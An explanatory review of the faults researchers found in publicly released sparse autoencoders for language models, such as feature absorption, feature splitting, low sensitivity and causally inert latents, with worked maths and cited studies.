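# What outside researchers found wrong with publicly released sparse autoencoders

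## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what do developers release?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts are called latents. An SAE has thousands or millions of them, which together make up its dictionary, and many seem to represent a single concept, such as French text or a mistake in computer code. Since 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and a few others have released SAEs for anyone to download. Other researchers tested these SAEs and found latents that don't respond to text they should respond to, concepts that take several latents to cover, latents that never respond at all, and dictionaries that change when someone trains the SAE again.

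These faults matter because developers who say that a model "has a feature for" deception, or for Chinese, are often pointing at a single SAE latent. The reliability of that claim depends on how accurately the latent tracks the concept.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. The list then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. After 20 layers, the list is the starting list plus everything those layers added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers at any point inside the model its activations.

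Researchers can sometimes name a neuron, meaning one unit inside a layer, by looking at the texts on which it is most active, but often those texts have nothing to do with each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes this to superposition: the model represents more features (concepts) than it has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. A space with 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Any one neuron then lies partly along many of these directions and responds to all of them. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less informative, since no operation in the model singles them out.

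Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and methods like SAEs can return sensible-looking latents even without superposition. Sensible-looking latents are therefore weaker evidence about how the model works than they first appear.

### How an SAE works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write an SAE as two equations:

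$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ activations for one token, and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of $M$ numbers, one per latent. The first line is the encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. A latent "fires" on a token if its value is not zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies the direction of each latent that fired by that latent's value, then adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. $M$ is the dictionary's width. Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 have 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension of the activations.

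A latent has a rule for when to fire and a direction that it adds when it fires. Google's team starts training with the two aligned but doesn't keep them aligned, so they may end up representing different concepts.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $S$, is a penalty on latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Researchers report the outcome as L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token; a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Three recipes for sparsity are common:

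- L1 adds up the activations of all the latents and penalises the sum, which shrinks strong activations along with weak ones.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

An SAE is trained to rebuild activations from few parts. Researchers hope that the parts that minimise the loss are also the model's own concepts, but no term in the loss refers to meaning. If other parts give a lower loss than the model's concepts would, training favours those parts.

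This is also why Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the unit that the SAE learned and "feature" for the concept that the model may represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, which assumes that a latent matches a concept the model represents, when that still needs to be shown. After training, a latent has a number but no name. To name it, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. The short description it gives is the latent's label.

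### The measures that testers use

Most tests of a dictionary rely on a few standard tools.

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples of a concept. An SAE gets no such examples.
- A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only $k$ latents.
- Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).
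- Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are true cases of the concept.
- Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires.
- AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Ablation means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changes.

OpenAI made early use of these tools in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, the researchers fitted a separate probe to every latent and recorded the best result. The weakness, as they admit, is that the tester has to decide beforehand which concepts a good dictionary should contain.

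### The main public releases

Gao and colleagues published their SAEs for GPT-2, a small model that was already five years old, in June 2024. They also trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but released only a viewer for it. Gemma Scope followed in August with more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Few outside groups could repeat that, so outside researchers depend on what developers choose to publish.

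*Llama Scope* (2024), from a Chinese team, released 256 SAEs that together cover every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two SAEs, one for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B and one for a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B. It trained them on chat transcripts, while most of the other releases used the kind of text that goes into pretraining. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for all sizes of Gemma 3. Its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says that a new method, Matryoshka training, fixes certain flaws in the first suite. The most recent large release, Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), includes SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models. Alibaba Cloud says it trained them on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of what the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs received.

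| Release | Date | Language models | Widths | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | TopK, then converted to JumpReLU |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B (chat versions) | about 65K for the 70B model | Based on Anthropic's April 2024 recipe |
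| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | TopK, k = 50 or 100 |

Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* appears to have about 65,500 latents, judging by its file size. It is a single 4.3-gigabyte file, which is the size of an encoder and a decoder with that many latents for a model with 8,192-dimensional activations.

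### What is in a download, and what is missing

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model offers folders of weights for download, sorted by where in the model each SAE belongs, and a small configuration file that gives the exact L0. Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens* library (2024) can load an SAE with a few lines of code.

Labels are usually published separately from the autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, hosts pages for most of these releases, with example texts and machine-written labels. Goodfire provided its own labels only through a paid, hosted programming interface, which it withdrew in February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. By then Neuronpedia had added machine-written labels for the 70B model, of mixed quality. The label for latent 65279, "running large models", fits the words that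 the latent makes more likely.

 Neuronpedia's label for latent 45033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", with no score attached, and latent 44875 on Neuronpedia has no label at all.

Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from its 8B dictionary and 3.5% from its 70B dictionary, because some were dead (they never fired) and others represented harmful content. Safety researchers can request the full set, but no one else can count the dead latents or check what the full dictionaries covered.

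Developers also rarely release their training data. Goodfire's chat transcripts and Llama Scope's text are public, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the data behind Qwen-Scope and both Gemma Scope suites as proprietary. Developers even more rarely release second copies of their SAEs trained from another seed, the number that fixes a training run's random starting weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes some, but only for one combination of width and L0 in each group of SAEs that has them.

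Using a released SAE can also require preparatory steps that are easy to get wrong. Llama Scope's files need converting before use, and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes folding in a scaling factor, normalising the decoder's directions and adjusting the encoder to compensate. Alibaba's team left extremely large activations out of training for Qwen-Scope, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests six Qwen-Scope SAEs and 44 from other suites, notes that the cutoff is unspecified. An outsider who misses such a step is testing a different SAE from the one the developer trained, so a bad score may result from the outsider's mistake.

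### Who did the testing

Some of the people who tested these dictionaries had no connection to the developers, while others had helped to train them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped to train Gemma Scope, and both co-wrote a study of whether SAE latents make better probes than ordinary methods do. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote a study of dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and three colleagues studied latents that stop firing when a more specific latent takes over. Chanin and Bloom did not train Gemma Scope, but they maintain SAELens, and McDougall and colleagues thank Bloom for help with the demos of Gemma Scope 2.

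None of this disqualifies the work. People who built a dictionary know how to load it properly, and when they report that it falls short, they are arguing against their own interest. Their findings need more scrutiny when they excuse a fault. It also helps that McDougall and colleagues at Google asked for criticism. They list attacks on SAEs among the open problems they want others to work on, and they concede that nobody agrees on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

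Outside researchers also make choices that a reader should check. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits Gemma Scope 2 using only public models, SAEs and labels, because practitioners use these. Its main results come from SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. Google generally recommends wider SAEs, with 64,000 or 256,000 latents, and an L0 of 30 to 60. The audit repeats its main analysis at other widths and sparsity levels and finds the same pattern, which removes most of the concern that its results depend on the SAEs it chose.

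### Five things a claim about a latent can mean

*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that was given a prompt in English and switched to Chinese partway through its answer. Alibaba's team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on that answer and found a Chinese-language latent, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it, the Chinese disappeared. The team concluded that the model had entered an internal direction associated with Chinese generation. The statement "latent 6159 is the model's Chinese feature" could mean at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

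1. *The latent fires only on Chinese.* This is a claim about precision. If the latent also fires on Japanese, or on English text about Beijing, then seeing it fire does not show that Chinese is present.

2. *The latent fires whenever Chinese is present.* This is a claim about recall, and anyone who wants to treat silence as good news depends on it. Labels tend to overstate it. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop"; the much broader explanation "stop" still got a high score in an automated test.

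3. *The latent drives the behaviour.* Here the evidence is an intervention: ablation, or steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. The Qwen example supports this reading and does little for the others. Even so, an intervention can do more than its label promises. When Goodfire turned up a pirate-speech latent while asking Llama about the Andromeda galaxy, the model began to talk like a pirate and also got its facts wrong. At a high setting every factual claim was false, yet the language model that graded the answers still gave high marks.

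4. *The latent is the model's own unit, in a complete list of such units.* A latent can be useful without being a part that the model itself works with, and a dictionary can leave a good deal out. After Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Goodfire says outright that its SAEs capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

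5. *The latent keeps its meaning on new kinds of text.* Researchers find and label a latent on one collection of text and then rely on it elsewhere. For Qwen-Scope the distance can be large from the start, because six of its seven sets of models are base models, which predict text and have had no training as assistants, while the public mostly talks to assistants.

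## Why does a latent stay silent on text that fits its description?

A latent's label is based on texts where the latent fired, so the label doesn't show which texts the latent missed. To find those, a researcher has to know beforehand whether each input fits the label, which is easy to determine for spelling but hard for a concept like deception. The best-studied failures of recall therefore come from a simple task, naming the first letter of a word.

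### The S latent that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog", after listing a few other words with their first letters. Gemma does this well. The researchers recorded the activations at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then searched Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates.

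The probes had higher F1 scores than the latents in every SAE. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it runs from 0 to 1.

In one layer-3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its recall could be as low as 68% if its precision is perfect. It stays at zero on "short", even though Gemma can spell the word and the probe finds the S in Gemma's activations. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the single word "short", fires instead.

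Latent 1085 also carries some of the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires at about five times latent 6510's strength. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

Two ablations showed that the model uses the S component of latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues first ablated each latent in turn and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to the average score of the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. This result alone would prove little, because a model can't spell a word without information about which word it is processing, and the ablation could have removed that information. So the researchers removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the ablation.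 Ablating what remained, including whatever else identifies the word, had no significant effect, which showed that the original effect came from the S component.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A specific latent takes over the direction of a general one, and the general one stops firing. The reconstruction still contains the S direction, so the SAE has not lost that information. Readers can easily mistake latent 6510 for a complete S detector, because the examples on its Neuronpedia page show only words on which it fired.

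The gaps matter for interventions too. In a separate experiment, the team zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs, the model often gave the new letter, but the averages combined words where the edit worked completely with words where it had no effect. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, since zeroing a latent that is already silent does nothing.

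### Why training favours the gap

The concepts "starts with S" (the parent) and "short" (the child) form a hierarchy, because the child never occurs without the parent. Chanin and colleagues showed with a toy model that such a hierarchy is enough to cause absorption.

Researchers created four artificial features, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, and trained an SAE with four latents on sums of them. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. The researchers then made one of the other features, the child, appear only together with the parent, still on 5% of inputs. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of both features.

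Counting active latents shows why.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per feature | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, and absorption uses a sixth fewer active latents. But with absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall drops to 80%, while its precision stays at 100%.

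An SAE that pays a penalty for each active latent, as Gemma Scope's do, saves exactly this difference. The L1 penalty adds up activations instead of counting latents, so it needs a separate argument. Chanin and colleagues prove the case with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). With the toy model's frequencies, the average L1 cost is

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20,$$

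which falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof has a loose end, though. The child latent's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, and a longer direction lets a latent contribute more for the same activation. Many developers rule this out by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2.

The argument survives that restriction with a smaller saving. If both directions have length 1, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ to produce the sum of the two features. On inputs that contain the child, the L1 cost is then

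$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Averaged over all inputs, the cost goes from 0.30 to 0.27. Since every step towards absorption lowers the loss, training longer or more carefully won't remove it.

In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. A toy version of the experiment showed the same pattern with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch.

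The parent's latent can weaken even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When Chanin and colleagues let the child appear without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired beside the child at only 0.67 instead of 1. When they restored the strict hierarchy but let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at 0.22 beside the child and went silent once the parent's strength fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption. A monitor that alerts only above a threshold would also miss many of these cases.

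### How much absorption there is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues went through the following steps for each letter.

1. They found the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding another latent as long as it raised F1 by more than 0.03. A letter with separate upper-case and lower-case latents thus gets both.
2. They collected the words that the full linear probe classified correctly and on which all the main latents were silent, taking a random 200 if there were more.
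3. On each of these words they estimated the ablation effect of every latent.
4. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and led the runner-up by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{true positives of the linear probe}}$$

The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at examples, but they say a wide range of values works equally well (for instance, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0).

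They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and SAEs they had trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Rates also varied widely by letter, but showed no obvious difference between layers.

The metric works only up to layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. It relies on ablating latents at the word's position, but by about layer 18 the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. From then on, ablating latents at the word changes nothing, whether or not absorption has occurred.

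The absorption metric also undercounts in the layers where it works. If two latents share the parent's direction, neither may lead by enough to be counted, and if the main latent fires weakly, the metric leaves the word out. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the metric to all layers and to both of these cases in *SAEBench*, a public set of eight tests for SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes one of the resulting scores, the "absorption fraction", as detecting latents that fire more weakly than they should. Chanin and colleagues had considered dropping the ablations to cover all layers, but decided against it because the metric would no longer show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

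*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49, measured with SAEBench, for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. It isn't a Gemma Scope SAE, but Gemma Scope's users would recognise the model, width and sparsity.

Spelling may be an unusually bad case, because thousands of words start with each letter and every one of them could get its own latent. There is some evidence that absorption also affects latents that track meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. This example was hand-picked,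 so it doesn't show how often absorption happens. But someone using the wider SAE's counterpart latent to find female characters would miss Lily, who presumably appears in many of the stories.

### Changing L0 trades one error for another

Sparser SAEs absorb more, but choosing a higher L0 to reduce absorption raises recall and lowers precision on the first-letter task. Across Gemma Scope, latents from SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words. Latents from SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but fired on the wrong letter more often.

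The best average F1 came at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Google recommends a similar range, 30 to 60, for Gemma Scope 2. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any of these values as the optimum, because the best L0 differed by letter. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

F1 also weighs false alarms and misses equally, which few users want. Someone who searches for a concept and reads every hit by hand can tolerate false alarms and should prefer a higher L0. A lower L0 is better for someone who wants to conclude that the concept is present whenever the latent fires, since that requires few false alarms. A claim that a latent serves both purposes should be supported by both precision and recall, measured on the same SAE.

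### Matryoshka SAEs

The main reply to absorption is a change to the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss that Bussmann and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

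In the toy example, suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for the parent feature but none for the child. On an input with both features, if the parent latent stays silent, the squared error now rises from 1 to 2, because both features are left unexplained instead of only the child. Once the parent latent supplies the parent's direction, a child latent in a larger dictionary does best by adding only the child's direction.

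Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption in tests. On the children's stories, one with 25,000 latents had a latent for Lily and a latent for female words that still fired on her name. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train.

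Two later comparisons also favour Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that, of seven designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. This result is only partly independent, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda also co-wrote the earlier paper, and the test is the same first-letter task. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features are known. Matryoshka latents matched those features best, despite poor reconstruction. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents had died.

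A rate of 0.05 means some absorption remains, and it may understate the problem for rarer features. The nested loss protects a parent only if some dictionary contains the parent's latent without the child's. If both latents first appear at the same size, every dictionary has both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does without nesting. In the SAE that Bussmann and colleagues tested, more than half of the latents appear only at the largest size. First letters are very common features, so their latents are probably in the small dictionaries, where the protection is strongest. A rare concept such as a particular kind of deception could easily end up at the largest size together with all its special cases.

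The small dictionaries can also introduce an error. In the toy example, a parent latent that has to work without a child latent reconstructs best if its direction leans slightly towards the child's. *Feature Hedging* argues more generally that correlated features break narrow SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents at a different sparsity.

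The Gemma Scope 2 technical paper claims less for Matryoshka training than Google's announcement does. McDougall and colleagues mention the method only briefly and list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. They evaluate reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability, but report no absorption rate. A large improvement over the first Gemma Scope is likely, but the absorption rate of 0.05 comes from Bussmann and colleagues, whose SAEs on Gemma used BatchTopK, while those in Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU.

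### Latents that miss text like their own examples

The first-letter task needs a concept that someone has chosen and labelled. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to test thousands of latents without such a concept. For each latent, they collected 15 texts on which it fired, asked a language model to write ten more like them, and measured the share of new texts that made the latent fire. This share is the latent's sensitivity. A bad label couldn't lower the score because the language model never saw a label.

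Most Gemma Scope latents had high sensitivity. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Within each width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, as expected from the first-letter results.

The averages include some latents that have high interpretability scores but often stay silent on text that fits their descriptions. In one of the million-latent SAEs, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use their descriptions to predict quite accurately when they fire. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. A latent with a convincing description therefore usually fires on most of the new texts, but readers can't identify the exceptions from the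 descriptions alone.

To check whether the language model had simply written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples and unrelated texts. People then rated the texts without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The sample is small and one of the authors helped with the rating, but the gap is narrow enough to attribute most of the failures to the latents.

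The true averages are probably lower, because the researchers left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and latents that stopped firing when the text around the example was cut short. This removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs, and the remaining ones tend to be common and simple.

Sensitivity and absorption also measure different things. New texts modelled on latent 6510's examples would mostly contain words it already fires on, so the latent could score well on sensitivity and still miss "short". Sensitivity fell with width in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs.

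### Losing a place in the top k

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also stay silent because other latents scored higher. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase of it. Common latents nearly always did. Among rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that still fired fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. Dictionary width made almost no difference.

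With a large $k$, the scores around the cutoff are close together, and a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved a latent from 128th place, just inside the cutoff, to 155th. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that a higher L0 goes with higher sensitivity. But a larger $k$ also lets in more weak firings, which are the ones a paraphrase eliminates. A latent's strong firings may be just as reliable as before. The two teams also tested different latents, and some rare latents may track the wording itself, so they should change when the text is paraphrased.

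It is unclear how far this applies to public TopK releases such as Qwen-Scope. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 10 million tokens, a fiftieth of what Alibaba used, and averaged the activations over each text before running the SAE on them. In their test on a Qwen2.5 model, rare latents did much better than on GPT-2, with a sensitivity of 0.99 at $k = 32$ and 0.93 at $k = 128$. They also tried adding a loss term to keep a latent ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555 for GPT-2, but made no real difference for Gemma 2 9B.

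### Matching directions that never fire

Researchers sometimes count a concept as found solely because a latent's decoder direction lies close to that of the known concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such latents fire when the concept is present. He calls a latent causally inert if it never fires in those cases, since ablating it then changes nothing.

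In a toy model, he found a cause that doesn't require a hierarchy. A model short of space can store two features as opposite directions on one line. The SAE gives that line a single latent, which fires for one feature and never for the other. But the usual similarity score ignores the sign, so the latent looks like a near-perfect match for both. In a well-trained toy SAE, 2 of 22 matched latents were inert for this reason, despite similarities above 0.999. Steering against the latent's direction still produced the missing feature, so successful steering doesn't show that a latent can detect the feature.

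Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, for a deliberately degraded SAE. That is 17 of 22 latents, but most of the 22 had not passed the similarity test. When he repeated the audit with a more controlled procedure, 3 of the 18 latents that passed were inert.

Bal then audited a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of 0.5 or more, and one of those seven latents was inert. Bal reports this rate as 14% and warns against generalising from it. The 95% confidence interval for one case in seven runs from below 1% to about 58%.

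Even the one case is uncertain, because it rests on only eight prompts, and a latent that fires on 30% of true cases would stay silent on all eight about 6% of the time. The concept directions were also crude. Bal computed each as the difference between the average activations on the positive and the negative prompts, and the same latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

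## Is one concept held in one latent?

Often several latents share one concept, and how many depends on the dictionary's width and sparsity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic named this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where they compared dictionaries of different widths for the same one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, and it seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

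One of the three latents responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the team noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for. The model's predictions suggest that some splits of this kind are real. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

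Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise by merging similar ones. They also saw that latents could merge as well as split as the dictionary widened, so the pattern was not a simple tree. A later theoretical paper, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), casts doubt on the conjecture by arguing that a widening SAE keeps refining its categories until every separate direction in the data has its own latent. Such a dictionary would be closer to an index of the training data than to a list of the model's concepts. By the same argument, dictionary learning splits hierarchies whether or not the model represents the broad concept, so splitting can't show that the model lacks it. Anthropic's team left the question open in a January 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, saying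 that features might be only a useful abstraction.

### Two latents for the letter L

Gemma Scope also has a concept split between two latents. In a layer-0 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents that matched their probe for words starting with L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L".

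They detect such splits with the rule from their absorption test, under which going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents must raise the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. Going from one latent to two raised F1 sharply for L but hardly at all for N. In cases like L, a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The threshold determines which splits the test can see. A latent that never fires wrongly and catches a share $r$ of the true cases has

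$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If a second latent catches all the remaining cases, F1 rises to 1, but that rise exceeds 0.03 only if the second latent catches at least about 6% of the cases. The test therefore detects concepts split into a few large pieces but misses latents that take only a word or two, like the "short" latent that absorbs part of the letter S. Its count of splits is a lower bound on the number of latents that carry the concept.

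In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, letters were split among latents more often as L0 fell. Chanin and colleagues report a trend with width only for absorption, not for splitting. The evidence that wider SAEs split concepts more comes from Anthropic's comparison and from the theory.

### What a small dictionary leaves out

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a wider dictionary only divides concepts more finely. If so, a narrow one would still cover everything, just coarsely. The paper defines canonical units as a set of parts that is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no part breaks down further). Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

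Their method for testing completeness, called stitching, takes a latent from a larger SAE, adds it to a smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be what the small SAE fails to reconstruct. If the new latent fires at strength $f$ along a direction $d$ of length 1, the squared error becomes

$$\|e - f d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot d) + f^2.$$

Adding the latent reduces the error only if $e \cdot d$ is greater than $f/2$, meaning that more than half of what the latent adds was missing before. Leask and colleagues call latents that reduce the error "novel latents". If the small SAE already covers the direction, the new latent adds it a second time and the error rises. They call these "reconstruction latents" and swap them in for their counterparts in the small SAE instead of adding them.

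Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by cosine similarity. On SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one usually reduced the error if its closest counterpart had a similarity below 0.7. When the team compared a 1,536-latent SAE with a 768-latent one, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) fell below that threshold. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two SAEs. Ordinary variation between training runs explains little of this, because SAEs of equal size shared 94% of their latents by the same standard.

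One of the novel latents in the larger SAE fired on "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error averaged 3.29 on inputs where this latent fired, against 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error also rose on these inputs, but by half as much.

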